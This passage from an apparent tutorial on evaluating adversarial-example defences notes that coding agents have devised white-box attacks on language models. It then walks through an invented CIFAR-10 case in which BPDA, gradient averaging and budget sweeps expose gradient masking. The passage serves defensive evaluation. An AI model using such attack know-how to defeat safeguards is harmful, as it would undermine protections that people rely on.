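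These numbers are out of date. The benchmark's public results, in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, include no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and coding agents have improved greatly since. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised new white-box attacks that beat more than 30 existing methods against language models. The agents did much worse without access to the code of earlier attacks.

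### A worked evaluation

A hypothetical defence adds slight random noise to a CIFAR-10 image, rounds each pixel to one of 16 levels and passes the result to an adversarially trained classifier. The defence classifies 84% of unaltered images correctly, and its designers report 80% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An evaluator takes 1,000 test images and counts an attack as successful if the defence is wrong in a majority vote over 11 runs. The numbers in this example are invented.

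| Test, in order | Reading | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the classifier without the noise and rounding | PGD leaves 49% | The attack code works, and 49% is the first figure for the defence to beat. |
| Compare the gradient with the loss | The gradient is zero on all ten images tried, but the loss changes over longer distances | The reported 80% reflects little more than random starting points. |
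| Use BPDA for the rounding | 61% | The rounding was masking the gradient. |
| Average gradients over the noise | 51% with 20 draws per step, 51% with 40 | The noise was masking it too, and more draws would probably not help. |
| Run 400 steps instead of 100 and keep the best point | 49% | The search has nearly converged, at least to a local maximum. |
| Raise the budget | 21% at 16/255, 3% at 32/255, 0% at 0.5 | The attack shows no sign of failure at large budgets. |
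| Add targeted attacks, Square Attack and perturbations from the classifier alone | 46%, 60% and 50% separately, 45% together | The loss function mattered slightly, and black-box attacks have no advantage. |
| Plant adversarial examples | The attack finds 98%, random guesses 9% | The attack can find rare examples through the noise and rounding. |

This order saves work, because a zero gradient makes every later result from a gradient attack meaningless. It also lets the evaluator measure each cause separately. Had the evaluator repaired everything at once, they could not have told how much of the drop from 80% to 45% came from the rounding and how much from the noise.

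The evaluator then runs the same final set of attacks on the classifier alone, which still classifies 46% of the images correctly. The difference is only ten images out of 1,000, so the noise and rounding add no measurable robustness. The classifier may well be robust on many of the remaining images. The tests have ruled out several ways the attack could have failed, but robust accuracy on these images could still be anywhere from 0% to 45%. A network of this size is probably too large for a verifier to determine the actual figure.
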